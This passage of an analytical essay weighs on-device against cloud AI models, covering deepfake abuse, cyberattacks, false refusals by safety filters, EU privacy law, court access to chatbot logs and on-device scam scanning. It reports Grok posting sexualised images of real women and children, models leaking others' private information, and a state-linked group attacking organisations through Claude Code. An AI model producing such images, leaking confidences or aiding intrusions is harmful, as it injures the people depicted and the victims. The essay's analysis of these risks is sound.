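In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter real photos of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women within nine days.

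The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period and used AI to help classify them (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). It judged 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, to be sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The estimate assumes that the sample was representative.

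The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. Given the sample size, this estimate rests on roughly 100 pictures, so the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower. Not every sexualised image is illegal, and the estimates don't measure how many of the adults shown had consented.

Even with those caveats, the episode is strong evidence that running a model in the cloud doesn't ensure that its provider will prevent misuse. xAI could see every request and refuse any of them, but for more than two weeks it didn't use that control effectively. According to Newswav, X introduced the editing feature on 29 December, limited it to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

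X could add restrictions to Grok after release, which the maker of a downloaded image generator can't do. Researchers could estimate Grok's output because it posted images publicly. They can't take a random sample of the pictures on private laptops, so the estimate of millions of images from Grok doesn't show that cloud services produce most sexual fakes.

School cases are closer to case (c), where a student has a photo of a classmate. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Eleven boys had helped to make or spread the images. In Romania, a high school student used similar technology on 11 classmates.

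These apps are hard to classify as local or cloud. An app on a phone may send the photo to a server, and a nudify bot inside a messaging service runs on its operator's computers. The operator could refuse the request, as xAI could have done, but has little reason to because fake nudes are its product. The student in case (c) could get the picture from one of these services without installing an image generator. For this harm, running models locally may therefore add little beyond what bad cloud services already offer.

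British children are reporting more of these images. Under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may not involve AI, and the child usually can't find out which tool made the image.

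### Fraud and cyberattacks

Fraud victims have the same problem. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. The employee could not see what computer had produced the fakes. NCMEC describes a crueller scheme in which an offender makes a fake nude picture of a child who refused to send a real one, then uses it as blackmail, sometimes for money. Scam emails are even harder to trace, because plain text carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it.

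OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports about criminals and government hackers who misuse their models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic could investigate because the group's requests passed through its servers.

These reports are good evidence that serious attackers use cloud models despite the monitoring. They can't show that attackers prefer cloud models, because the companies mainly see their own customers.

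There is less evidence of attacks with open-weight models, and it can be misleading. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced it had found ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype made by researchers at New York University.

Experiments can at least show what an open-weight model makes possible. When developers repair a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the repaired code can become public before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and attack people who still have the old version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced such attacks for six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim.

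Skilled hackers could already do this by hand, so the added risk comes from the lower price and the larger number of people who could do it. That added risk matters for case (d), the attempt to break into a company's network, though the attacker could run the same model on a rented server.

### What fits on a phone, a laptop or a workstation

The most capable open-weight models are much too large for a home computer. The memory needed for a model's weights, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. The table applies this formula to models stored at 4 bits per parameter. Most of the model sizes come from *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), and Kimi K3's comes from the investor Tunguz.

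| Hardware | A model of suitable size | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | Nanbeige 4.1 3B | 3 billion | 1.5 GB |
| Laptop with 32 GB of memory | Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 15 GB |
| Home workstation with 96 GB | Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 53 GB |
| Group of data-centre machines | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

A model also needs memory for the conversation, so these are minimum figures.

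Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models fall between three and seven months. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of ability, a gap about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

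The lag looks somewhat longer in hacking, the skill that Moonshot tried to reduce in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public benchmarks. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

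All of these figures describe the best open models, which few people can run at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, a home user with such a card now has roughly the capability that the leading cloud services offered in late 2025. Phones can only run much less capable models.

A lag of several months gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers can run an equally capable model without supervision. It doesn't protect against misuse for which older models are already good enough, such as writing convincing scam emails or making fake nudes.

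### What a filter prevents when people can switch

A worked example shows how much depends on whether blocked users go elsewhere. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose people send 1,000,000 requests to the model built into a phone, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 100 malicious requests and 999,900 harmless ones. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones would block 90 malicious requests and 49,995 harmless ones.

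The filter doesn't prevent 90 misuses, because some of the blocked users will switch to another local model. If 80% of them switch and get what they want, 72 misuses happen anyway and the filter prevents 18. If only 30% switch, 27 happen anyway and the filter prevents 63. As a formula:

misuses prevented = requests × malicious share × share caught × (1 − share who switch)

The table adds a more precise filter, which catches just as many malicious requests but refuses only 0.5% of harmless ones.

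| Blocked users who switch | Harmless requests refused | Misuses prevented | False refusals | False refusals per misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 18 | 49,995 | 2,778 |
| 30% | 5% | 63 | 49,995 | 794 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 18 | About 5,000 | 278 |
| 30% | 0.5% | 63 | About 5,000 | 79 |

Whether 2,778 false refusals are too many to prevent one misuse depends on how bad the misuse is. If each refusal wastes a minute, together they waste about 46 hours of other people's time. That would be far too much to prevent an insulting poem, but well worth it to prevent a sexual image of a child. Some false refusals do more harm than wasting a minute, though. For example, Apple's filter blocked an app's check for users in deep distress.

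At 80% switching, even if this filter caught every malicious request, it would prevent only 20 misuses instead of 18. Cutting false refusals from 5% to 0.5% would let through about 45,000 more harmless requests.

Nobody has good measurements of how many people switch to another tool after a refusal, but the share surely varies by type of harm. Offenders on forums that ban cloud tools already have their own models, so a filter on a phone's built-in model would stop almost none of them. A student who impulsively decides to humiliate a classmate may give up after one refusal, or may find a nudify app within minutes.

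The share of requests that are malicious also varies with the task. If it were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the original filter would prevent 1,800 misuses even if 80% of blocked users switched, with about 28 false refusals for each misuse prevented. A tool that undresses people in photographs could easily have a malicious share that high or much higher. A diary summariser almost certainly doesn't, so the people its filter blocks will mostly be like the woman in case (a).

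## What privacy law says about data that stays on the device

European data protection law places no duties on the woman who asks her phone to summarise journal entries about a violent crime (case (a)) or pastes them into a cloud chatbot (case (b)), even though the entries name other people. But in case (b) a company also handles the text, and it does have duties. In the United States, moving the text to a company's servers mainly affects how easily police, courts and opponents in a lawsuit can get it.

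### The household exemption

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to almost any computerised handling of information about an identifiable person. Article 2(2)(c) exempts individuals who do this "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without that exemption, anyone who keeps contacts on a phone would need a legal basis for doing so and might have to notify each contact.

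The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity and who can see the result, regardless of which device processes the data. The EU's Court of Justice set limits on an equivalent exemption in an older directive in two cases. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church worker put up web pages about 18 colleagues. The pages mentioned that one of them had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The court ruled that publishing such details to an unlimited audience was not a private activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner installed a security camera after attacks on the family's house. The camera also filmed the street and the house opposite, so the exemption didn't apply. The homeowner might still have had a lawful reason to film, but had to follow the data protection rules.

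The journal's owner is therefore exempt if she keeps the summary to herself, but not if she posts it on a public website. A therapist who summarises patients' notes on an identical phone isn't exempt, because that is work. Under *Ryneš*, someone wearing smart glasses that record and summarise what passers-by say might also fall outside the exemption, even if every recording stays on the glasses.

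Keeping data on the device can still be evidence that an activity is private. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Mobile Applications Under the Scrutiny of the CNIL*, the French regulator CNIL says the exemption may cover health apps that store data locally, have no outside connection and serve only personal purposes. An app that summarises its user's glucose readings entirely on the phone would fit that description.

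The UK kept the household exemption in its own version of the GDPR after it left the EU.

### Who is the controller?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Two or more can be joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, confirms that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. A cloud provider therefore can't rely on its customers' exemption. In case (b), the provider needs a legal basis for handling the journal, must keep the text secure, and must delete the text once there is no longer a good reason to keep it.

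Recital 18 doesn't settle case (a), because it covers only companies that are already controllers or processors. Supplying a model doesn't automatically make a phone maker either one. Recital 78 says that producers of software "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account, which suggests that not every producer has a controller's duties.

However, a vendor can be responsible for data it never receives. In two 2018 rulings, one about a Facebook page and the other about Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on their home visits, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. But both organisations had their own purposes. The page's owner wanted visitor statistics, and the religious community wanted to organise its preaching. A phone's summariser normally serves only the user's purpose, so the phone maker is probably not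 a controller for the summary in case (a).

That changes if the vendor collects data for itself, such as crash reports containing parts of the journal. CNIL makes a similar distinction for companies that supply ready-made code to app publishers. A supplier that builds profiles of users for the publisher may be a processor, but one that uses the data to improve its own service is a controller (Simmons & Simmons).

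A safety filter is harder to classify because it partly serves the vendor. When Apple's filter checks a journal entry, it may protect the user, but it also protects Apple's reputation. Someone could argue that this makes Apple a joint controller for the check. That argument seems weak if the filter only blocks the request, since Apple learns nothing from it, but it would be much stronger if the filter reported the user to Apple.

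### Access to the device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, often called the cookie rule, protects the device as well as the data. Anyone who stores information on a user's device, or gains access to information already there, needs the user's consent. Consent is not required for transmitting a communication or for whatever is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested. The rule covers all information, personal or not, so a company can break it without being a controller under the GDPR. CNIL (2025) deals with the two laws separately in its recommendation on mobile apps. The UK has a similar rule in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations.

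Guidelines from the EDPB (2024), the board of EU data protection regulators, explain how the EU's cookie rule applies to techniques other than cookies. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) calls the board's interpretation of "storage", "information" and "access" very wide, and notes that the final guidelines differ little from the 2023 draft. According to *New Draft Guidelines on Tracking Techniques under ePrivacy Directive* (2023), the rule can even cover processing on the user's own device, when software there produces information and makes it available to selected companies through an interface on the device. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice and consent* (2023) describes this category as local processing where information leaves the device.

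This applies to some uses of Chrome's Prompt API. Suppose a shopping site asks the model on a visitor's computer to guess the visitor's circumstances from what they typed, then sends the word "pregnant" to an advertiser. The visitor's text never leaves the computer, but the label does, so the site probably needs consent. If the visitor instead asks the site to summarise some product reviews, the site can rely on the exception for a requested service.

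The model is also information stored on the device, so Chrome raises a question under Article 5(3) when it downloads its model without asking. Google could argue that the model is part of a browser the user chose to install. But someone who only wanted to read the news might reasonably answer that they never requested a language model.

Article 5(3) also affects how vendors can design safety measures. Client-side scanning that reports what it finds gives the vendor access to information from the device, so the vendor would need consent or an exception. A filter that blocks a request without reporting it gives the vendor no access to the user's text. Someone planning to misuse a model has little reason to consent to scanning. The vendor could make consent a condition of using the model, but a regulator might not accept that because the GDPR requires people to give consent freely.

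### Has the Digital Omnibus changed these rules?

The EU had not changed either rule by early December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part that delays AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the part about data is not yet law (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, before the two negotiate a final text.

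The Council of the EU's June note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) doesn't list the household exemption among the planned changes to the GDPR.

Article 5(3) may change more. The Commission wanted to move the rule into the GDPR where it concerns individuals' personal data, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The Council prefers to keep the rule in the ePrivacy Directive and add exceptions. These would include measuring a website's audience and keeping the user's device secure, according to Rudl, and preventing fraud, according to the Council of the EU note. None of these exceptions clearly covers a report that someone asked a model for forbidden material.

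One draft provision could make on-device models harder to patch. The Council of the EU's May draft of the *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would let companies install security updates without consent only if the updates didn't change how the software works and users could turn off automatic installation. A new filter that stops a model from writing ransomware changes how the software works, so if that wording survives, the vendor might need consent or another exception to install it. That would be awkward, because the ability to patch on-device models partly makes up for the lack of monitoring.

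### Why a cloud log is easier to obtain than a phone's contents

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The main constitutional protection is the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. But under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers.

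In *Riley v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, because a phone can reveal so much about its owner's life.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended some of that protection to records held by a company, ruling five to four that the government needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location history. The Court described the decision as narrow and otherwise left the third-party doctrine in place. A chatbot log can reveal at least as much as a location history. But people type prompts deliberately, whereas a phone sends its location automatically, so a court could decide that *Carpenter* doesn't cover chatbot logs.

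Police often get a warrant for the contents of online accounts anyway, so the practical differences between searching a phone and getting a cloud log may matter more than the legal ones. Police have to find, seize and unlock a phone to search it, and American courts disagree about whether they can force the owner to reveal the passcode. They can get a cloud log by sending an order to the provider, which has a readable copy, and the user may not find out until later.

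Police with a warrant may still be able to break into a phone and search it, and a journal app that backs up to the cloud may leave a copy of the entries there.

Opponents in civil cases can also ask for chatbot records. *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes *The Washington Post* calling chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the newspaper found at least 12 cases in two years in which chatbot conversations had served as evidence. That number is tiny compared with the more than a billion people who use AI, but the reporters probably missed many cases.

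### Court orders about chatbot logs

In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. The order covered most consumers' chats, including ones they had deleted, but not those of customers on the Enterprise plan or with a zero-retention agreement. The duty to save new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

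Almost none of the people who wrote those chats were involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI had promised to delete their chats, but a court order overrode that promise. A judge couldn't order a phone maker to preserve journal summaries it never received.

Running a model locally doesn't make a conversation legally privileged. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes a February 2026 case in which a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had written with Anthropic's Claude. One of the judge's reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data, so Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality. That reason wouldn't have applied if he had used a model on his own laptop. But the judge also noted that Claude isn't a lawyer, which would be true of a local model too.

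*Private Thoughts, Public Evidence* (Giannoni, 2026) describes chatbot records as an emerging form of evidence in civil cases. A court can also order people to produce relevant files from their own devices, so the journal's owner could have to hand over her summary if it mattered to a lawsuit. Keeping it on her phone helps because the request would have to come to her, and she could object before anyone saw the text.

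On 3 December 2026, a judge in California ordered OpenAI to make public the ChatGPT conversations of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that victims, their families and the provincial government are suing the company. OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts what online services may disclose, protected the logs. The judge rejected this argument but allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*.

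The case also shows why a company might want such logs. OpenAI said after the attack that its abuse detection had flagged the shooter's account in 2025, and that it had banned the account without telling the police. The monitoring didn't prevent the killings, but it gave OpenAI a chance to warn someone, which no company would have had if the shooter had used an offline model.

### Limits on monitoring and limits on answers

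Privacy law gives companies reasons to limit logging and human review, both of which help them catch misuse. Abuse logs contain intimate text that hackers can steal and courts can demand. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In an earlier privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties" (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

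If courts restricted this kind of review, fewer strangers would read people's diaries. But cloud providers would also find it harder to notice requests for help breaking into a company's network, as in case (d).

The GDPR doesn't ban abuse monitoring. A provider can claim a legitimate interest in preventing harm, as long as it collects only what it needs and users' interests don't outweigh its own. These conditions favour short retention periods and automated checks that send only the most worrying conversations to human reviewers.

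Privacy law has much less to do with which requests a model should refuse. The prompt in case (d) contains nobody's personal data, so the GDPR gives no reason to allow or refuse the attack code on any machine. In case (a), the household exemption frees the journal's owner from a controller's duties, but it doesn't determine whether Apple's model should summarise a description of violence. The exemption also doesn't override other laws, so breaking into a network is a crime even if the attacker does it from home for fun.

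There are exceptions when the output is about a real person. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a provider whose chatbot falsely accuses someone of murder may have to block that answer. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Clothoff, a "nudify" service, to stop processing Italian users' data.

The authority could act against Clothoff because a company was processing the photos. In case (c), a student who makes a similar fake of a classmate on a laptop and shows it to nobody may be covered by the household exemption. The law treats the two cases differently because of who is processing the photo and why, even though the pictures could be identical. The exemption sensibly limits a data protection authority's power over private homes, but it is a poor reason for an image generator to be more willing to make the fake.

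### Does private cloud inference count as a device?

Private cloud inference offers more privacy than an ordinary cloud service, but not necessarily as much as running the model on a phone. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of searching personal documents with AI. It rates fully local systems high for privacy and control, and rates confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data on a server, medium because the isolation reduces exposure but the data is still processed remotely.

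The GDPR probably requires a similar distinction. A company can process personal data without any employee reading it, so a provider whose server decrypts and summarises a journal is likely to be a controller or processor. The Commission's version of the Omnibus might have exempted the provider, because information would not have been personal data for a company that had no realistic means of identifying the person. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council decided to keep the existing definition.

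The Council of the EU's May draft is more permissive about one narrow use, checking a person's identity from their face or fingerprints. It treats the data as under the person's "sole control" when it stays on their device, or when a company stores it in encrypted form and only the person holds the key. In both cases, the company must be technically unable to read the data. A similar rule for AI would help private cloud inference, but Apple's Private Cloud Compute might not meet the key condition, because the server also needs a key to decrypt each request.

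For court orders, private cloud inference is closer to on-device inference than to an ordinary cloud service. If the system works as Apple describes, Apple has no record of past requests to hand over. A judge could still order Apple to start keeping them. When OpenAI received a similar order, it only had to stop deleting chats, but Apple would have to write new software and add it to its public software log, where outside researchers could notice the change.

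It is also unclear whether an American court could force Apple to write that software. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on the question.

For logging and human review, a private cloud that outsiders can inspect deserves much the same treatment as a phone. An ordinary cloud provider that only promises not to look at users' requests does not deserve that treatment, because a court could order it to start saving them without users noticing.

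## When the data on a device is about other people

Running a model on a phone keeps data away from companies and makes it harder for courts to reach. But much of that data also belongs to people other than the phone's owner. Message threads include other people's writing, a group photo can show a dozen faces, and an address book holds numbers that friends gave to the owner personally. Meeting recordings and work files contain information about colleagues and customers, most of whom don't know that a model is processing it.

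People who call data "theirs" may mean that they own the device, that they may lawfully read the file, or that the file is about them. These often come apart:

| Data | Who owns the device | Does the user have lawful access? | Whom the data describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journal on the writer's phone | The writer | Yes | The writer and everyone named |
| A friend's message about an illness | The recipient | Yes | The friend |
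| A group photo | The person who took it | Yes | Everyone in it |
| A customer file on a work laptop | The employer | Yes, for the job | The customers |
| A stolen customer file | The thief | No | The customers |

The ownership argument for looser rules is based on who owns the device, and OpenAI assumes that users have the right to share what they upload, which is a question of access. Both leave out what the people described in the data would accept.

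### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a way to think about what privacy people can expect when their data is on someone else's device. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) sums up the theory as the view that privacy is appropriate information flow. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information.

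Judging a flow of information requires knowing who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shared it, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". For example, a patient expects a family doctor to tell a specialist about a heart condition, but not to tell the patient's employer.

Suppose a friend sends a long message about a cancer diagnosis and asks the recipient to keep it quiet. The recipient wants a summary to help remember the treatment dates. If the phone's own model writes it, nobody else learns anything, so the recipient has kept it quiet. An ordinary cloud chatbot would send the text to a company that may log it, which the friend never agreed to. It is less clear whether this breaks the norm, because many people already keep such messages in cloud email and customs for chatbots are still forming. *Countering Privacy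 Nihilism* accepts that norms don't cover every flow of information, so the theory sometimes gives no answer.

The bigger risk comes after the assistant has stored the friend's message. Two weeks later, the recipient might ask it to write to their manager about taking a day off, and it might explain that the friend has cancer. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this contextual migration. Its example is an assistant that takes medical details a user shared while seeking health advice and uses them in an email to a colleague. An assistant that runs entirely on a phone can make the same mistake, because running locally keeps the data from the vendor but not from the people the assistant writes to.

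In case (c), where a student loads a classmate's photo into an image generator, the theory easily distinguishes the two pictures if the student shares them. A birthday cartoon for friends who have already seen the photo probably fits the norms under which the classmate shared it, but a humiliating fake sent round the school doesn't. The theory helps less if the student makes the fake and shows it to nobody, because no information has reached anyone new. Most people would still think the student had wronged the classmate. Explaining why requires another principle, such as a person's right to a say over sexual pictures of themselves.

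Language models don't apply these norms reliably. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had models play two people in a conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holders shared the information with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with people who weren't entitled to it. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models protect information about people other than the user, cites a 2024 benchmark in which leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. Models in that benchmark often behaved differently when they carried out a task than when they answered a direct question, so a model that can explain why the diagnosis is confidential may still put it in the email.

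Developers tend to simplify the problem. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that see the user's screen, blocks whole categories of sensitive content unless the user's settings for that session allow them. It doesn't track who shared what with whom, so it can't tell the friend's diagnosis from the user's own. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises earlier systems for building in fixed norms taken from laws, surveys or their designers' judgement. A simpler safeguard is for the assistant to show the user what it is about to send and to whom, since the user has knowledge of the friend that the software lacks.

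### Microsoft Recall

Recall, a Windows feature, regularly saves snapshots of the screen so the owner can search for something they saw earlier. The snapshots stay on the PC. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. According to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, the early version left passwords, financial information and private keys in unsecured text files. After a backlash, Microsoft delayed the release until October, then delayed it again. The general rollout began in April 2025.

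In the redesigned version of Recall, owners have to opt in. The PC encrypts the snapshots and ties the keys to the owner's sign-in, so other users of the same machine can't decrypt them. Microsoft says a separate security chip guards the keys. Owners can pause Recall or exclude particular apps and websites. A filter that runs on the PC by default is meant to stop Recall from saving snapshots that show sensitive details such as card numbers. Tom's Hardware tested a preview version in *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* and found that the filter worked on two shopping sites but missed such details elsewhere.

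These changes protect the owner from thieves, other users and Microsoft, but they don't protect the person at the other end of a chat. If the friend with cancer sets the message to vanish after a day, Recall may still have a picture of it months later, and even a perfect filter for card numbers wouldn't prevent that. Keeping the picture breaks the condition on which the friend shared the news, perhaps without the recipient thinking about it.

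The encrypted messaging app Signal objected for this reason. In May 2025 it began blocking Recall by default on Windows 11, and complained that Microsoft had given app developers no proper way to opt out. Signal blocks Recall by marking its own window as copy-protected, as film services do. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* confirms that Recall doesn't store copy-protected content. The marking can interfere with screen readers for blind users, so Signal lets people turn it off, and the sender can't tell whether the recipient has done so.

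Recall remains optional, and Microsoft still calls it a preview on its page about the filters. All of its controls belong to the PC's owner. Microsoft could give other people some protection by leaving messaging apps out of Recall unless the owner adds them. Owners would lose a useful feature, since old chats are the sort of thing people want to search for, but they could restore it with one setting.

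### A phone that reads messages to protect its owner

Sometimes a device's owner needs protection from the person messaging them. Scams make up more than half of Singapore's crime cases and have cost victims over S$4 billion since 2019, according to the Thai news site posttoday (2026). Many scammers use encrypted chats, which a company can't scan on its servers. Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, therefore moved the scam check onto the phone, as Siew (2026) explains in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*.

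The project was announced on 14 October 2026. It uses small versions of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, and sends no data to the cloud, according to *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026). GovTech released an Android test version, AntiScam Pango, on 4 November.

Pango reads the notifications that WhatsApp, Telegram and text messages produce. To save power, the AI model analyses a conversation only if a lighter check first finds a risky message. The model looks for signs of manipulation, such as someone posing as an official, pressing for a quick decision or asking for a one-time passcode. The developers trained it on anonymised scam reports. According to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026), the app shows a warning with its reasons but doesn't block or delete anything, and for now it mainly recognises scams in English. It can miss messages that arrive in muted chats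 or while the owner has the conversation open, because these may not produce a notification (Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?*).

posttoday gives the app's accuracy as 89% but no rate of false alarms, which matters more for a tool that reads everything. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is a scam (an invented figure) and that the app judges 89% of scams and 89% of harmless messages correctly. In 100,000 messages it would catch 89 of the 100 scams and wrongly flag about 11,000 harmless messages. Owners would soon ignore it. Pango must do far better than that on harmless messages to be any use, but the 89% figure can't show how much better.

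Pango also checks messages from saved contacts, because a thief may have taken over a friend's account (Pango's *Will the app warn me about someone in my contacts?*). Google's scam detection for messages is on by default but skips people in the owner's contacts (Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*). Its version for phone calls also skips contacts and is off by default (Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*). Skipping contacts leaves conversations with friends unscanned, but it misses scams sent from a friend's hijacked account, which are among the most convincing.

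Most friends would probably accept the check itself, because no other person reads their messages. Storing the messages is harder to defend. Pango's *How long are scanned messages saved on my phone?* lists storage periods of 7, 14 or 28 days for owners to choose from, so a disappearing message may be kept here too. Messages are stored so that owners can look back at an alert, and saving only the flagged ones would mostly achieve that.

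### Warning the owner and reporting to someone else

Pango sends a message to GovTech only if the owner reports it, and it first shows the owner what it will send, including the sender's number or handle. Owners can also choose to share general information about scam patterns, which doesn't include the text of messages (Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?*).

Singapore's older ScamShield app went further. According to ScamShield's *FAQ*, the app used an algorithm on the phone to check texts from unknown senders and sent those it judged to be scams to the police and the National Crime Prevention Council. Both apps run their checks on the phone, so users can't tell from the term "on-device" who will learn the result.

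Mistakes do more harm when software reports to outsiders. If Pango mistakes a friend's joke for a scam, the owner can see that it was a joke. But if the phone sends the joke to the police, a stranger reads it, and the friend may never find out. Owners also have reason to switch off software that might report them, so a vendor that wants the reports has to stop owners from switching it off. This conflict hardly arises with scam texts, because the owner is the victim and the report is about a stranger.

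An intermediate case arose in 2021, when Apple announced a feature that would blur nude pictures in children's messages and warn the child. The phone would also have alerted the parents of a child under 13 who viewed the picture anyway. Critics feared that the alert could out gay children to hostile parents, and Apple removed it before release. Apple still offers the warning, under the name Communication Safety.

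### Apple's plan to match photos

In the same announcement, Apple proposed to check photos on iPhones for known child sexual abuse images. This was client-side scanning in the full sense, because confirmed matches would have led to a report about the phone's owner.

The phone would have calculated a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each photo being uploaded to Apple's iCloud storage. The hash was meant to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the photo. The phone would have compared this hash with the hashes of known abuse images from child-protection organisations, then attached the encrypted result to the photo. Neither the owner nor Apple could have read an individual result. Apple could have decrypted the results for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then have looked at copies of those photos before reporting the account to NCMEC.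 Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

Within two weeks, outside researchers had extracted a version of the hashing software from Apple's operating system and produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes. But critics objected to much more than the software's accuracy. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning privately stored data would create new ways for thieves to get at the data and could lead to demands for bulk surveillance.

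### The case for scanning and the case against it

A child in an abuse image is also a person whose data sits on somebody else's device, and few people have a stronger interest in where that data goes. Every new copy repeats the harm, and victims may spend decades wondering who has seen them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. Someone with no such images loses very little, since the check reveals nothing about photos that don't match. When a service uses end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read the messages, so the phone may be the only place left to check.

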